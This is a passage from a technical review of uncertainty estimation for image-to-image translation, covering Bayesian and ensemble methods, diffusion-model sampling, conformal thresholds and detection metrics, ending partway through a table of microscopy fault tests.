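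SVI stores two numbers per weight and draws new weights for every pass. On a toy problem, Chan and colleagues' Bayesian network took 70 seconds to train and 8.7 seconds to make 10,000 predictions, compared with 30 seconds and 0.7 seconds for their own method. They did not try the Bayesian network on CT scans because of the computation required.

The toy problem also shows that a cutoff chosen for one method would be useless for another, because the methods' variance estimates differ so much in scale. As the training set grew from 100 to 800 points, the Bayesian network's epistemic variance fell from 0.091 to 0.012, while that of Chan and colleagues' method fell from 0.00019 to 0.0000018. Both declined, as they should, but the Bayesian network's estimate was more than 400 times larger with 100 points and more than 6,000 times larger with 800.

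Flipout is a way to make this kind of training more efficient. If all the images in a batch share one random draw of the weights, the noise affects all of them in the same way and training becomes erratic. Drawing separate weights for every image would be slow. Flipout draws one perturbation $\Delta W$ and flips its signs differently for each image $n$:

$$\Delta W_n=\Delta W\circ\big(r_ns_n^{\top}\big)$$

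Each entry of $r_n$ and $s_n$ is randomly $+1$ or $-1$. Normal noise is symmetric around zero, so the flipped noise is as likely as the original. The trick resembles BatchEnsemble, but with random signs instead of learned vectors. In comparisons of uncertainty methods, "Flipout" usually means SVI with Flipout layers. Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro included it, along with dropout and DropConnect, in their comparison on brain scans.

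Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds noise to the training steps. With $n$ training pairs, a random batch $B$ of $b$ pairs and step size $\epsilon$, each step is

$$w_{t+1}=w_t+\frac{\epsilon}{2}\Big(\nabla\log p(w_t)+\frac nb\sum_{i\in B}\nabla\log p(y_i\mid x_i,w_t)\Big)+\xi_t,\qquad \xi_t\sim\mathcal N(0,\epsilon I)$$

Without $\xi_t$, this is ordinary gradient training with a prior on the weights, and the network settles into one solution. The noise keeps the weights changing, and if the steps are small and the run is long enough, the network visits different weights roughly in proportion to their probability given the data. Copies saved during the run form an ensemble, and the spread of their predictions estimates epistemic uncertainty.

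Sampling with SGLD takes one long training run, storage for the saved copies and one pass per copy for each image. Copies saved close together are similar, and a run of practical length may stay near its first solution, which is also a concern with Snapshot and FastEnsemble. Adversarial training adds another problem because SGLD samples from a distribution defined by a fixed loss, but a GAN generator's loss changes whenever its discriminator does.

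### Networks that predict their own variance

A variance head is an extra output that predicts a noise variance $\sigma^2$ for each pixel alongside the predicted value $\mu$. Training minimizes the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, which Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also use to train their ensemble members. The predicted variance estimates aleatoric uncertainty and requires only one forward pass.

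The loss is a sum over the training images, so for an unfamiliar image $x^*$, no term contains $\sigma^2(x^*)$, and the predicted variance is whatever the fitted weights happen to produce. The predicted value $\mu(x^*)$ is equally unconstrained, but an ensemble produces several such values whose disagreement can be measured, whereas a single predicted variance has nothing to be compared with.

*Reliable training and estimation of variance networks* (2019) illustrates this using points from the curve $x\sin x$ between 0 and 10, with noise that increases with $x$. Within that range, the fitted mean was almost perfect but the fitted variance was too low. Outside it, the mean became badly wrong and the variance did not rise. *Robust uncertainty estimates with out-of-distribution pseudo-inputs training* (2022) found the same failure in a related method and corrected it by also training on artificial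 inputs outside the data. This correction again requires deciding in advance what unfamiliar images look like, which is difficult.

### UGAC: a variance head for unpaired translation

Upadhyay and colleagues added a more flexible variance head to CycleGAN and called the method Uncertainty-aware Generalized Adaptive Cycle Consistency (UGAC). CycleGAN's cycle loss penalizes absolute differences, which amounts to assuming that errors follow a Laplace distribution of the same width at every pixel. UGAC instead gives each pixel its own generalized Gaussian distribution. If $r$ is the difference between the restored pixel and the original, its density is

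$$p(r)=\frac{\beta}{2\alpha\,\Gamma(1/\beta)}\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{|r|}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta}\right]$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, $\alpha$ sets the width and $\beta$ sets the shape. A $\beta$ of 2 gives a Gaussian and a $\beta$ of 1 gives a Laplace distribution. Smaller values give heavier tails, so that large errors are less surprising. Each generator outputs an image, a map of $\alpha$ and a map of $\beta$, and the cycle loss for each pixel becomes

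$$\left(\frac{|r|}{\alpha}\right)^{\beta}-\log\frac{\beta}{\alpha}+\log\Gamma\!\left(\frac1\beta\right)$$

When $\alpha=\beta=1$, both logarithms are zero, which leaves the absolute difference used in CycleGAN. When $\beta$ is below 1, the penalty rises ever more slowly as the error grows, so a few pixels with large errors have less influence on training.

The aleatoric variance has a closed form:

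$$\sigma^2_{\text{aleatoric}}=\frac{\alpha^2\,\Gamma(3/\beta)}{\Gamma(1/\beta)}$$

The predicted variance depends strongly on the shape parameter $\beta$. For $\alpha=0.1$, the variance is 0.005 at $\beta=2$, 0.02 at $\beta=1$ and 1.2 at $\beta=0.5$. The last value is impossible for a pixel confined to a scale from 0 to 1, whose variance cannot exceed 0.25. A small change in the $\beta$ map can therefore dominate the uncertainty map. To estimate epistemic uncertainty, Upadhyay and colleagues run the generator 50 times with dropout on and compute the variance of the outputs. They add this to the predicted variance to get the total uncertainty.

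The models were trained on clean images from four datasets: street scenes, aerial photographs with maps, building facades and brain MRI scans. At test time, three kinds of noise were added to the images, at three levels each. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the Gaussian noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and the uniform noise ranged from 0 to 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. Under impulse noise, each pixel had a probability of 0.15, 0.30 or 0.45 of being replaced by a random color.

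The main measure was the similarity between a model's outputs for the noisy and clean versions of an input, averaged over the noise levels. UGAC was more stable than the other methods in all twelve combinations of noise and dataset. Under Gaussian noise, its average structural similarity was 0.87 on the brain scans and 0.78 on the street scenes, against 0.70 and 0.31 for CycleGAN. This measure ignores the true target, so a network that returned the same image for every input would get a perfect score. A separate test on street scenes compared predicted label maps with the true ones. Their overlap started at about 0.24 for both methods and fell to 0.20 for UGAC and 0.05 for CycleGAN at the highest level of Gaussian noise.

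These results are good evidence that UGAC tolerates noise, but the main experiments do not measure whether its uncertainty scores separate noisy inputs from clean ones, which detection would require. Upadhyay and colleagues do show that the average uncertainty of a brain scan rises with its average error. Tolerating noise could even make it harder to detect, because a network that filters out noise well enough to return the same image may also return the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ maps.

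The terminology has added to the confusion. *Uncertainty-aware Generalized Adaptive CycleGAN* (Upadhyay, Chen and Akata, 2021), which presented an earlier version of the method, described noisy test images as OOD and reported "stronger robustness towards OOD test data". The later version uses the term "unseen perturbations" and leaves anomalous inputs to future work.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Regularization for Image-to-Image Translation*, Vats, Farup and colleagues (2024) used a model with the same kind of variance head to translate images from a swallowed capsule camera into color-enhanced versions. They pasted circles and rings onto test images as anomalies, and the plain variance head often failed to mark them. After they added a penalty on differences in $\beta$ between neighboring pixels, the uncertainty map covered the shapes clearly.

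The evidence for the improvement consists of a few example images. The penalty's weight was $10^{-12}$, so on images of 490 by 490 pixels, even an average difference of 1 between neighboring pixels would add only about $2\times10^{-7}$ to the loss. The variance loss, by comparison, had a weight of $10^{-4}$. With a penalty this small, ordinary variation between training runs might explain part of the improvement.

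### Repeated sampling from one model

A diffusion model starts from random noise, so running it repeatedly on one input gives different outputs even though its weights stay the same. If the model has learned its task well, those outputs cover the plausible targets, and their spread shows how ambiguous the input is. Repeated sampling needs no extra training, but it takes many passes through the model.

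GANs can also produce different outputs for the same input if their generator uses noise, which pix2pix's did not. *Gen-Fab* (Azimi, Grinberg and colleagues, 2026) fed 16 random numbers into the middle of a pix2pix generator that predicts microscope images of optical chips from their designs. The samples imitate the small differences between chips made from the same design. On unfamiliar designs, the predictions overlapped with the real shapes by 89.8%, compared with 85.8% for an ensemble of U-Nets and 83.4% for Monte Carlo dropout. These figures measure accuracy on unfamiliar designs, not how well the model detects them.

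Researchers disagree about what to call the spread of such samples. *MRI-to-CT synthesis using drifting models* (2026) computes the standard deviation over 20 samples from one model and calls it epistemic. *DiffSOS* (2026), on ultrasound imaging, computes the variance over 10 samples from one diffusion model and calls it aleatoric. "Aleatoric" is the better label because the weights never change, but the spread is only the model's estimate of the ambiguity. On an unfamiliar input, that estimate is as unconstrained as a variance head's output.

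Flow matching is a relative of diffusion that moves noise to an image along a smooth path. In *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation*, Tsakonas, Ivaldi and Mouret (2026) argue that training favors paths that change little when the input changes, so an invalid input still leads to coherent, low-variance outputs. Their proof bounds the change in path in terms of the distance between inputs, so it better explains why a slightly unfamiliar input might go unnoticed than why a very unfamiliar one would.

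### Separating the two kinds in diffusion models

With several diffusion models and several samples from each, the variance decomposition applies directly. Let $\hat x_{ij}$ be sample $j$ from model $i$. Chan and colleagues compute

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AU}}=\operatorname{mean}_i\big[\operatorname{Var}_j(\hat x_{ij})\big],\qquad \widehat{\mathrm{EU}}=\operatorname{Var}_i\big[\operatorname{mean}_j(\hat x_{ij})\big]$$

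The aleatoric estimate is the average spread within a model, and the epistemic estimate is the spread of the models' average images.

The epistemic estimate is too high when the number of samples per model, $N$, is small, because an average of $N$ samples still contains some sampling noise. The expected estimate is roughly the true epistemic variance plus $1/N$ of the aleatoric variance. If these variances are 0.01 and 0.04 at some pixel, the estimate is about 0.05 with one sample per model, most of it sampling noise, and 0.0104 with 100. An ensemble of diffusion models that each run once, with their own random noise, therefore measures mostly total variance.

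Training the models takes a lot of computation, so Chan and colleagues developed HyperDM. A second network, the hypernetwork, turns random numbers into complete sets of weights for a diffusion model, and each set acts as an ensemble member. Training took 49 minutes, about a ninth of the time for ten separate models. In one test, the researchers added metal implants along the spine in a CT image. The epistemic maps of both HyperDM and the ensemble highlighted the implants, while the dropout map did not. On weather maps with an artificial hot spot over Canada, HyperDM isolated the spot better than the ensemble, and dropout marked the central United States instead. Each test used a single altered image, so there is no detection rate.

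Gupta and colleagues try to exclude sampling noise altogether. They fix the random noise and calculate how uncertainty about the weights would change the result. If $\Sigma_t$ is the epistemic covariance of the partly denoised output at step $t$, then

$$\Sigma_{t-1}=a_t^2\,\Sigma_t+b_t^2\,J_t\,\Sigma_\theta\,J_t^{\top}$$

where $\Sigma_\theta$ describes the uncertainty about the weights, $J_t$ is the sensitivity of the network's output to each weight, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are constants of the denoising schedule. To keep this affordable, they use a random subset of weights from all layers. On a toy dataset of nine clusters, the method assigned high uncertainty to points generated between clusters, which an earlier method, BayesDiff, had rated as safe. The main tests used synthetic time series, so its value for image translation is still unknown.

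The largest test on images comes from *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (Ou, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026). Its diffusion model predicts how a CT scan of the abdominal aorta would look after an injection of contrast agent. The training scans contained no stents, the mesh tubes that surgeons place in damaged arteries. The test set came from other hospitals, and 1,575 of its 5,950 slices showed stents. Most methods used 400 samples per slice. The AUROC ranges below cover four ways of reducing the uncertainty map to a single score.

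| Method | What varies between samples | AUROC for stents |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | Starting noise | 0.79–0.85 |
| Altered inputs | Rotation, scale and cropping of the input | 0.80–0.85 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Starting noise and dropped units (rate 0.5) | 0.77–0.83 |
| Ensemble of four | Starting noise and trained model | 0.78–0.81 |
| HyperDM | Generated weights (epistemic part) | 0.75–0.81 |

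Repeated sampling from a single model did as well as any method that varied the weights. All the stent slices came from 18 patients, so the small differences between methods are weak evidence, but there is no sign here that epistemic uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs better than uncertainty from ambiguity does. However, the ensemble was not a clean test of epistemic uncertainty, because Ou and colleagues describe its uncertainty as the variance over all the samples, which mixes the two kinds.

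They did separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty for HyperDM, and the two maps had a rank correlation of 0.96 within the aorta. This could mean that both kinds of uncertainty rise in the same places, or it could come from the sampling noise described above. With 20 samples for each set of weights, one twentieth of the aleatoric variance is added to the epistemic estimate. If predictions hardly differ between sets of weights, the "epistemic" map is mostly a scaled-down copy of the aleatoric one.

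## Turning an uncertainty map into an alarm, and scoring the alarm

An uncertainty map has a value for every pixel, but a laboratory usually has to decide whether to use, check or discard the whole virtual stain. It therefore needs a rule that reduces the map to one uncertainty score, and a threshold above which the score triggers an alarm. Some studies also convert the spread into an expected error. A fault that is obvious in the map can disappear at any of these steps.

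### From a map to one score

The usual score is the mean uncertainty over all pixels, which is poor at detecting small faults. In the CycleGAN ensemble of Siddiqui and colleagues, the median tile score was about 39 and the interquartile range was 3.4. Suppose a tile of 256 by 256 pixels has an uncertainty of 39 everywhere except on a crystal of 20 by 20 pixels, where it is 120. The crystal covers only 400 of the 65,536 pixels, so it raises the mean from 39 to about 39.5, far less than the ordinary variation between tiles.

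| Score | Value with the crystal |
|---|---|
| Mean of all pixels | 39.5 |
| Mean of the top 5% of pixels | 48.9 |
| Highest mean in any 32-by-32 patch | 70.6 |
| Mean of the top 1% of pixels | 88.5 |
| Maximum | 120 |

Real maps are uneven, so the top 1% of a clean tile also lies above its mean, and the contrast would be smaller. The maximum is also sensitive to estimation noise. If ten members had the same true spread at every pixel of a grayscale image, and the pixels were independent, the highest of 65,536 estimates would still be about twice the true value.

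Scores based on the top few percent of pixels depend on image size. In a 512 by 512 pixel tile, the same crystal would give a top-1% score of about 51 instead of 88, because the top 1% would include many more ordinary pixels.

*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of reducing an uncertainty map to a single score on ten OOD tests in image segmentation. The plain mean was close to chance in six of them. It did well when the unfamiliar part was large, as with big malignant nodules in lung scans. The worst score overall was the average of all pixels above a fixed threshold, which can fall when uncertainty rises. With a threshold of 0.7, two pixels at 0.9 and 0.65 give a score of 0.9. Adding 0.1 to both lowers the score to 0.875, because the second pixel now passes the threshold and enters the average.

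Some of the best scores were averages within each predicted class, but translation models don't predict classes. Another good score combined several others. Guarino and colleagues computed these for a set of familiar maps, fitted a probability distribution to the results and flagged any map whose combination of scores was improbable. This method could be adapted to translation, though it did badly on colon tissue from a new medical center. *U-SEG* (2026), also on segmentation, leaned towards aggregating over the whole image, so no score is safe to adopt without testing.

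Siddiqui and colleagues average uncertainty over tissue pixels only, which keeps empty glass from lowering the score. If a tile is 10% tissue with an uncertainty of 39 and 90% glass with an uncertainty of 5, the mean over all pixels is 8.4. A tile with more tissue would score higher even if its tissue were no more uncertain. But masking out the glass also excludes any fault there from the score.

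*Deep-learning in the bioimaging wild* (Griebel, Segebarth and colleagues, 2021) used a similar foreground average in a segmentation tool for fluorescence images of mouse brain. When 320 images were ranked by this score, the 32 with a different fluorescent label took the first 32 places. Another 24 images were familiar except for some new structures, such as blood vessels, and most of these ranked only within the top 150. A likely reason is that the familiar parts of each image diluted the average.

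The alarm score can also be computed without an uncertainty map. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found that the average overlap between pairs of ensemble members' segmentations was the most consistent predictor of failure. The nearest equivalent for translation is the pairwise disagreement $D(x)$ between the members' outputs.

### From spread to expected error

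A standard deviation of 20 between members does not mean that the prediction is off by 20. To convert one into the other, Imboden and colleagues took images with known targets, grouped the pixel errors into bins and fitted a quadratic curve to the bin averages. For the example they print, the expected error at a pixel with standard deviation $\sigma$ is

$$u(\sigma)=1.318\times10^{-6}\,\sigma^2+1.026\times10^{-3}\,\sigma+7.662\times10^{-4}$$

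The curve is nearly straight, with the squared term contributing only about 11% of the total even at $\sigma=100$. Because the curve always rises, it leaves the ranking of pixels unchanged and cannot make the map better at locating faults. It does give users a scale for judging whether the expected error matters. Imboden and colleagues left out the top 10% of error values, where data were sparse, so the curve is least reliable for the largest errors.

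The curve that converts ensemble spread into expected error was refitted for every marker and imaging condition, which requires staining samples from each new condition. Refitting can also spoil a test of OOD detection. Suppose the spread is 10 on both normal and overexposed images, but the average error is 0.01 on the normal images and 0.03 on the overexposed ones. A curve fitted only to normal images gives both groups an uncertainty of 0.01, correctly showing that the ensemble's spread did not change. A curve refitted to the overexposed images gives them an uncertainty of 0.03, but the increase comes entirely from the measured errors used in the fit. For a fair test, the curve should be fitted once, on familiar images, and then kept fixed.

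Keeping the curve fixed also has a drawback, because the relation between spread and error changes. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) multiplied its predicted error ranges for knee scans by a fitted factor, which was 1.42 when the scanner collected a quarter of the usual data and 1.68 when it collected a sixth. Using 1.42 for the faster scans would make the ranges about 15% too narrow.

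Unpaired data have no matching targets to fit against, so Siddiqui and colleagues used the round-trip error as a proxy. This proxy misses any mistake that the return generator undoes.

### Choosing a threshold

The laboratory can set a threshold without stained targets or OOD examples. It holds out some familiar images from training, computes their scores and picks a value that only a chosen share of the scores, say 5%, exceed. Using training images would make the threshold too low, because the members agree on them more than on new images of the same kind.

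Conformal prediction turns this procedure into a guarantee. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the rule for outliers. With $n$ calibration scores and a permitted false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is

$$\hat q=\text{the }\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil\text{-th smallest calibration score}$$

For 1,000 calibration images and $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold is the 951st-smallest score. If a new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking. Only 50 of those places lie above the threshold, so the probability of a false alarm is 50/1,001, just under 5%. This argument requires no assumption about the network or the shape of the score distribution. It requires at least 19 calibration images, because with fewer, each place in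 the ranking has a probability above 5%.

The guarantee covers false alarms only. A score made of random numbers would satisfy it perfectly and detect 5% of OOD images.

*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes that the false-alarm guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets. A threshold set with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 5% will usually have an actual false-alarm rate between about 3.6% and 6.4%. With 100 images, the range is roughly 1% to 9%. The paper also offers a stricter guarantee that holds with a chosen probability for the calibration set actually in use, but using it means detecting fewer outliers.

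These figures hold only if the images are independent, and tiles from one slide are not. The liver study's test set has 16,290 H&E tiles from only five mice, so a threshold set on those tiles is much more reliable for those mice than for a new one.

A similar calibration can attach a guarantee to the map itself. Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues (2022), in *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging*, start with any rough estimate $\tilde u$ of the error at each pixel and form the interval $\hat f(x)\pm\lambda\tilde u(x)$ around the prediction. They choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

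$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i(\lambda)+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac1\delta}\;\le\;\alpha$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the share of true pixel values outside the intervals in calibration image $i$. With probability $1-\delta$, the intervals then contain at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the pixels in new images on average. For $\alpha=\delta=0.1$ and 1,000 images, the square root is 0.034, so at most 6.6% of calibration pixels may fall outside. With 100 images it is 0.107, and no $\lambda$ is large enough. Angelopoulos and colleagues used tighter bounds in their experiments.

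The rough estimate can be the spread of an ensemble's predictions. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026), on measuring three-dimensional shapes from projected stripes, used the standard deviation across a Snapshot ensemble, scaled by a single fitted multiplier. But a guarantee about the average pixel protects poorly against small faults, because intervals that cover 90% of pixels can miss every pixel of a crystal that takes up 0.6% of the tile.

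### When the data shift

Both guarantees require new images to come from the same source as the calibration images, and OOD images by definition do not. This is a serious problem for pixel intervals, which may become too narrow without any visible sign. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) shows the same failure in tumor classifiers trained on slides from three clinics. Conformal prediction was used to produce sets of possible labels, which contained the true label as often as promised on new images from those clinics, but not on slides from two others. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new clinics restored the guarantee, but Mehrtens and colleagues point out that someone would have to label a calibration set for every new clinic. The guarantee also failed when the proportions of the diagnoses changed.

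Coverage can fall far below its target after a shift. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), which used tabular data from the COVID-19 period, coverage was near the 90% target in validation but ranged from 12% to 100% afterwards. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) found that a guarantee calibrated on synthetic images did not transfer to real ones. It instead calibrated on synthetic images that a translation model had made more realistic, which cut undetected failures to a few percent of test images. This required real images from the new domain, but no labels for them.

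Giving more weight to calibration images of the kinds that are more common in the new setting can correct for a shift in which only the mix of inputs changes. However, this requires knowing how much more common each kind has become, and no weighting helps if the calibration set contains nothing like the new images. *Towards Distribution-Shift Uncertainty Estimation for Inverse Problems with Generative Priors* (2025) argues more generally that conformal methods need data from the shifted distribution, so they are of limited use when a shift first appears.

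Distribution shift is somewhat less of a problem for an OOD alarm than for a pixel interval. If a new scanner pushes 40% of tiles over the threshold and also harms the translation, the alarm has worked. If the translations are still good, the laboratory gets frequent false alarms, and the promised 5% false-alarm rate no longer holds. The worst case is a shift that lowers the uncertainty scores, perhaps because the ensemble members all fail in the same way. The conformal procedure would not reveal such a shift.

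### Measuring detection

Comparing two detectors at a single threshold can be misleading, so most studies report the AUROC, which covers all thresholds. For an uncertainty score $s$, with ties counting as half,

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=P(s_{\mathrm{OOD}}>s_{\mathrm{ID}})+\tfrac12P(s_{\mathrm{OOD}}=s_{\mathrm{ID}})$$

where ID stands for in-distribution. Suppose four familiar images score 1, 2, 3 and 4, and two OOD images score 3.5 and 5. The OOD image scores higher in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.875.

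A detector with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm. If the scores of familiar and OOD images follow normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 flags 43% of familiar images when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD ones. This false-positive rate at 95% detection is often more informative than the AUROC for a user who needs to catch nearly all OOD images.

The name has two meanings, depending on whether the threshold is set to catch 95% of the OOD images or to pass 95% of the familiar ones. *In or Out?* (2023) uses the second and counts the OOD images that also pass. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks, also fixes the share of familiar data at 95%. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (2023) warns that the choice changes the result. For example, if familiar scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard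 deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 3 and standard deviation 2, catching 95% of the OOD images means flagging 61% of the familiar ones, whereas passing 95% of the familiar images lets through 25% of the OOD ones. The AUROC is 0.91 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

Researchers can apply the same measures to the pixels of an uncertainty map. Imboden and colleagues drew boxes around impurities and mismatched cells, ranked all pixels by uncertainty and checked how many of the top $k$ fell inside a box. This tests whether the map locates the fault in an image already known to contain one, but not whether the image would have triggered an alarm.

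### Rare faults and false alarms

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends heavily on how rare OOD images are. Suppose a laboratory screens 10,000 tiles, of which 1% are OOD, with a detector that flags 95% of OOD tiles and 5% of familiar ones. It flags 95 of the 100 OOD tiles and 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones. Precision is 95/590, or 16%, so about five out of six alarms are false. Yet the detector is excellent by the usual standard, AUROC, which would be 0.99 if the scores of OOD and familiar tiles followed normal curves of equal width.

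With a stricter threshold, the detector has higher precision but misses more OOD tiles. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it raises 99 false alarms and catches 83 OOD tiles, for a precision of 46%.

Benchmarks often use equal numbers of familiar and OOD images, as Guarino and colleagues did. With 5,000 of each, the detector above would have a precision of 95%. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that the AUROC can look too optimistic when OOD cases are rare, and prefers the area under the precision-recall curve, which tracks precision as the detector catches more OOD cases. That area is meaningful for deployment only if the test set has a realistic share of OOD images.

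Another approach is to limit the share of false alarms among all alarms, called the false discovery rate. Bates and colleagues convert each score into a conformal p-value:

$$p(x)=\frac{1+\#\{i:s_i\ge s(x)\}}{n+1}$$

If 12 of 1,000 calibration images score at least as high as a new tile, the tile's p-value is 13/1,001, or about 0.013. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values of all $m$ tiles and finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most $kq/m$. It flags the $k$ tiles with the smallest p-values, and on average at most a fraction $q$ of the flagged tiles are false alarms. Bates and colleagues proved that this bound still holds when all tiles share one calibration set.

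The procedure can require a large calibration set. With 1,000 calibration images, no p-value can be smaller than 1/1,001. For 10,000 tiles and $q=0.1$, at least 100 tiles would have to outscore every calibration image before the procedure could flag tiles at that level. A slide with 30 badly damaged tiles might trigger no alarm.

Combining many tiles into one verdict on a slide raises a different problem: the tiles' p-values are not independent when they are computed from the same calibration set. Fisher's method, a standard way of pooling p-values, assumes that they are. Bates and colleagues calculate that this raises a nominal 5% false-alarm rate to 20.5% when there are three times as many test images as calibration images.

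### Group averages and single images

Studies often support a claim of OOD detection with a significance test on average scores. This tests whether the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, so with enough images even a tiny difference is significant. For example, if the average scores of 1,000 familiar and 1,000 OOD images differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the p-value is far below 0.0001, but the AUROC is only 0.56. A threshold with 5% false alarms would catch 7% of the OOD images, slightly more than the 5% caught by flagging images at random.

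Smaller groups need a larger difference to reach the same p-value. With 15 images per group, the number that Imboden and colleagues used for altered imaging conditions, p = 0.0001 corresponds to a gap of about 1.65 standard deviations. If the scores in both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC is about 0.88. That is a useful signal, but a threshold with 5% false alarms would miss half of the OOD images. Plotting the individual scores or reporting the AUROC would show how well the scores separate the two groups, without new data.

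### Scoring against translation error

The measures so far test whether the score detects unfamiliar inputs. Testing whether it detects wrong outputs means comparing it with the translation error, which requires true targets for the test images.

The simplest comparison is Pearson's correlation between score and error across images, but it depends on which images are in the sample. If one marker is bright, with large errors and a large spread, and another is dim, with small errors and a small spread, the pooled correlation can be high even if the score doesn't predict error within either marker. The correlation also doesn't measure how much a user would gain by discarding the images with the highest scores.

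An evaluator can answer that question directly with a rejection curve, by discarding the most uncertain 1% of images, then 2% and so on, and plotting the average quality of the rest. For segmentation, *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* recommends summarizing the curve by the area under it. Guarino and colleagues also did this, and their scores ranked differently than they had for OOD detection. The average of pixels above a fixed threshold, which was worst at detecting OOD images, was among the better scores for finding bad segmentations on some datasets, because the errors there lay along highly uncertain boundaries.

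For virtual staining, Oh and colleagues use a normalized version called Hallucination Rejection Preference (HRP). Let $Q$ be the similarity between a generated tile $G(s)$ and its true target $t$, and let $f$ be a confidence score, such as the negative of an uncertainty score. If $\lambda_p$ is the confidence cutoff that rejects a share $p$ of the tiles, the area under the rejection curve is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_f=\int_0^1\mathbb E\big[Q(G(s),t)\,\big|\,f(s)\ge\lambda_p\big]\,dp$$

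This area would be high for any good translation model, whatever the confidence score. HRP therefore compares it with two reference values:

$$\mathrm{HRP}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_f-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{oracle}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

Random rejection leaves the average quality unchanged, so $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}$ is just the mean of $Q$. The oracle always rejects the worst remaining tile.

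For example, four tiles with qualities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 have a mean quality of 0.7. As the oracle rejects none, one, two and three of them, the average quality of the rest is 0.7, 0.8, 0.85 and 0.9, which gives an area of 0.8125. A detector that mistakenly rejects the 0.7 tile before the 0.4 tile, then continues correctly, has averages of 0.7, 0.7, 0.85 and 0.9 and an area of 0.7875. Its area exceeds the mean by 0.0875 and the oracle's exceeds it by 0.1125, so its HRP is 0.0875/0.1125, or 0.78. Useless confidence scores give an HRP of about 0, and a detector that rejects good tiles first gets a negative HRP.

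HRP depends on the choice of $Q$, so a detector can do well at predicting low structural similarity and badly at predicting errors in the amount of collagen. HRP also becomes unstable when all the tiles are about equally good, because the oracle then gains little over random rejection and HRP is the ratio of two small numbers.

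## Tests on cell microscopy: artifacts, imaging faults and unfamiliar cells

Imboden and colleagues (2023) tested ensemble spread on cell images with known faults, such as crystals on the sample or the wrong kind of cell. Earlier work had already estimated uncertainty for microscope images predicted by a network. *Reliable deep-learning-based phase imaging with uncertainty quantification* (2019), for example, estimated "model" and "data" uncertainty, close counterparts of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, for images that show how a sample delays light. Imboden and colleagues went further by introducing one shift at a time and checking whether the uncertainty rose.

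The main models are ensembles of six U-Nets that predict five surface markers and a nuclear stain in stromal cells. Each surface marker had 279 to 616 training images and 53 to 71 test images, all from the same microscope. Imboden and colleagues removed images with blur or artifacts before training, so a crystal in a test image was new to the networks.

### Spread and error on familiar images

For single pixels, spread and error are only loosely related. Errors are mostly small where the six networks agree but range from small to large where they disagree, so a high standard deviation means only that a large error is possible. The relation is clearer when both are averaged over a whole field of view (one camera image). After converting spread to expected error with a fitted curve, Imboden and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.83 between a field's mean uncertainty and its mean absolute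 error, across the five markers and the nuclear stain.

That figure probably overstates how well uncertainty tracks error. Each marker had its own fitted curve, which pulls the marker's average uncertainty towards its average error, so differences in uncertainty between markers largely match differences in error by construction. Suppose two markers have average errors of 0.01 and 0.03, and the curves reproduce both averages exactly. If error and uncertainty are unrelated within each marker, and both vary with a standard deviation of 0.005, the pooled correlation is still 0.8.

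A second measure in the same study suggests that this is not the full explanation. Imboden and colleagues also computed the pixel-by-pixel correlation between each predicted image and its target, which does not change when an image is uniformly brighter or dimmer. This correlation fell as the mean uncertainty rose for every marker they tested.

The lower correlation, from mouse kidney, may be the most informative because the networks predicted only one stain, for the structural protein actin, so differences between markers could not inflate the result. With 300 training and 99 test images, the correlation between uncertainty and error was about 0.57, which means that uncertainty accounts for about a third of the variation in error between fields. If both quantities are normally distributed, discarding the most uncertain tenth of the fields would remove about 37% of the tenth with the largest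 errors. Discarding fields at random would remove about 10%, so uncertainty helps, but most of the worst fields would remain.

### Crystals, imaging faults and the wrong cells

Of the tests with unfamiliar inputs, the first five in the table use the CD105 model for stromal cells, and the last two use models that predict lipid droplets in prostate cancer cells.

| Shift | How it arose | Test fields | Effect on the prediction |
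|---|---|---|---|
| Crystals | Precipitate from the staining buffer | 488 | Strong errors at the crystal |
| Overexposure | Software edit | 15 | Blur and faint cell boundaries |
| Uneven illumination | Software edit | 15 | Cloudy signal in the overexposed corner |
| Wrong magnification | Software edit | 15 | Patchy CD105, which should cover the cell evenly |
| Wrong cell type | Prostate cancer cells | 15 | Substantial errors in cells that should show no CD105 |
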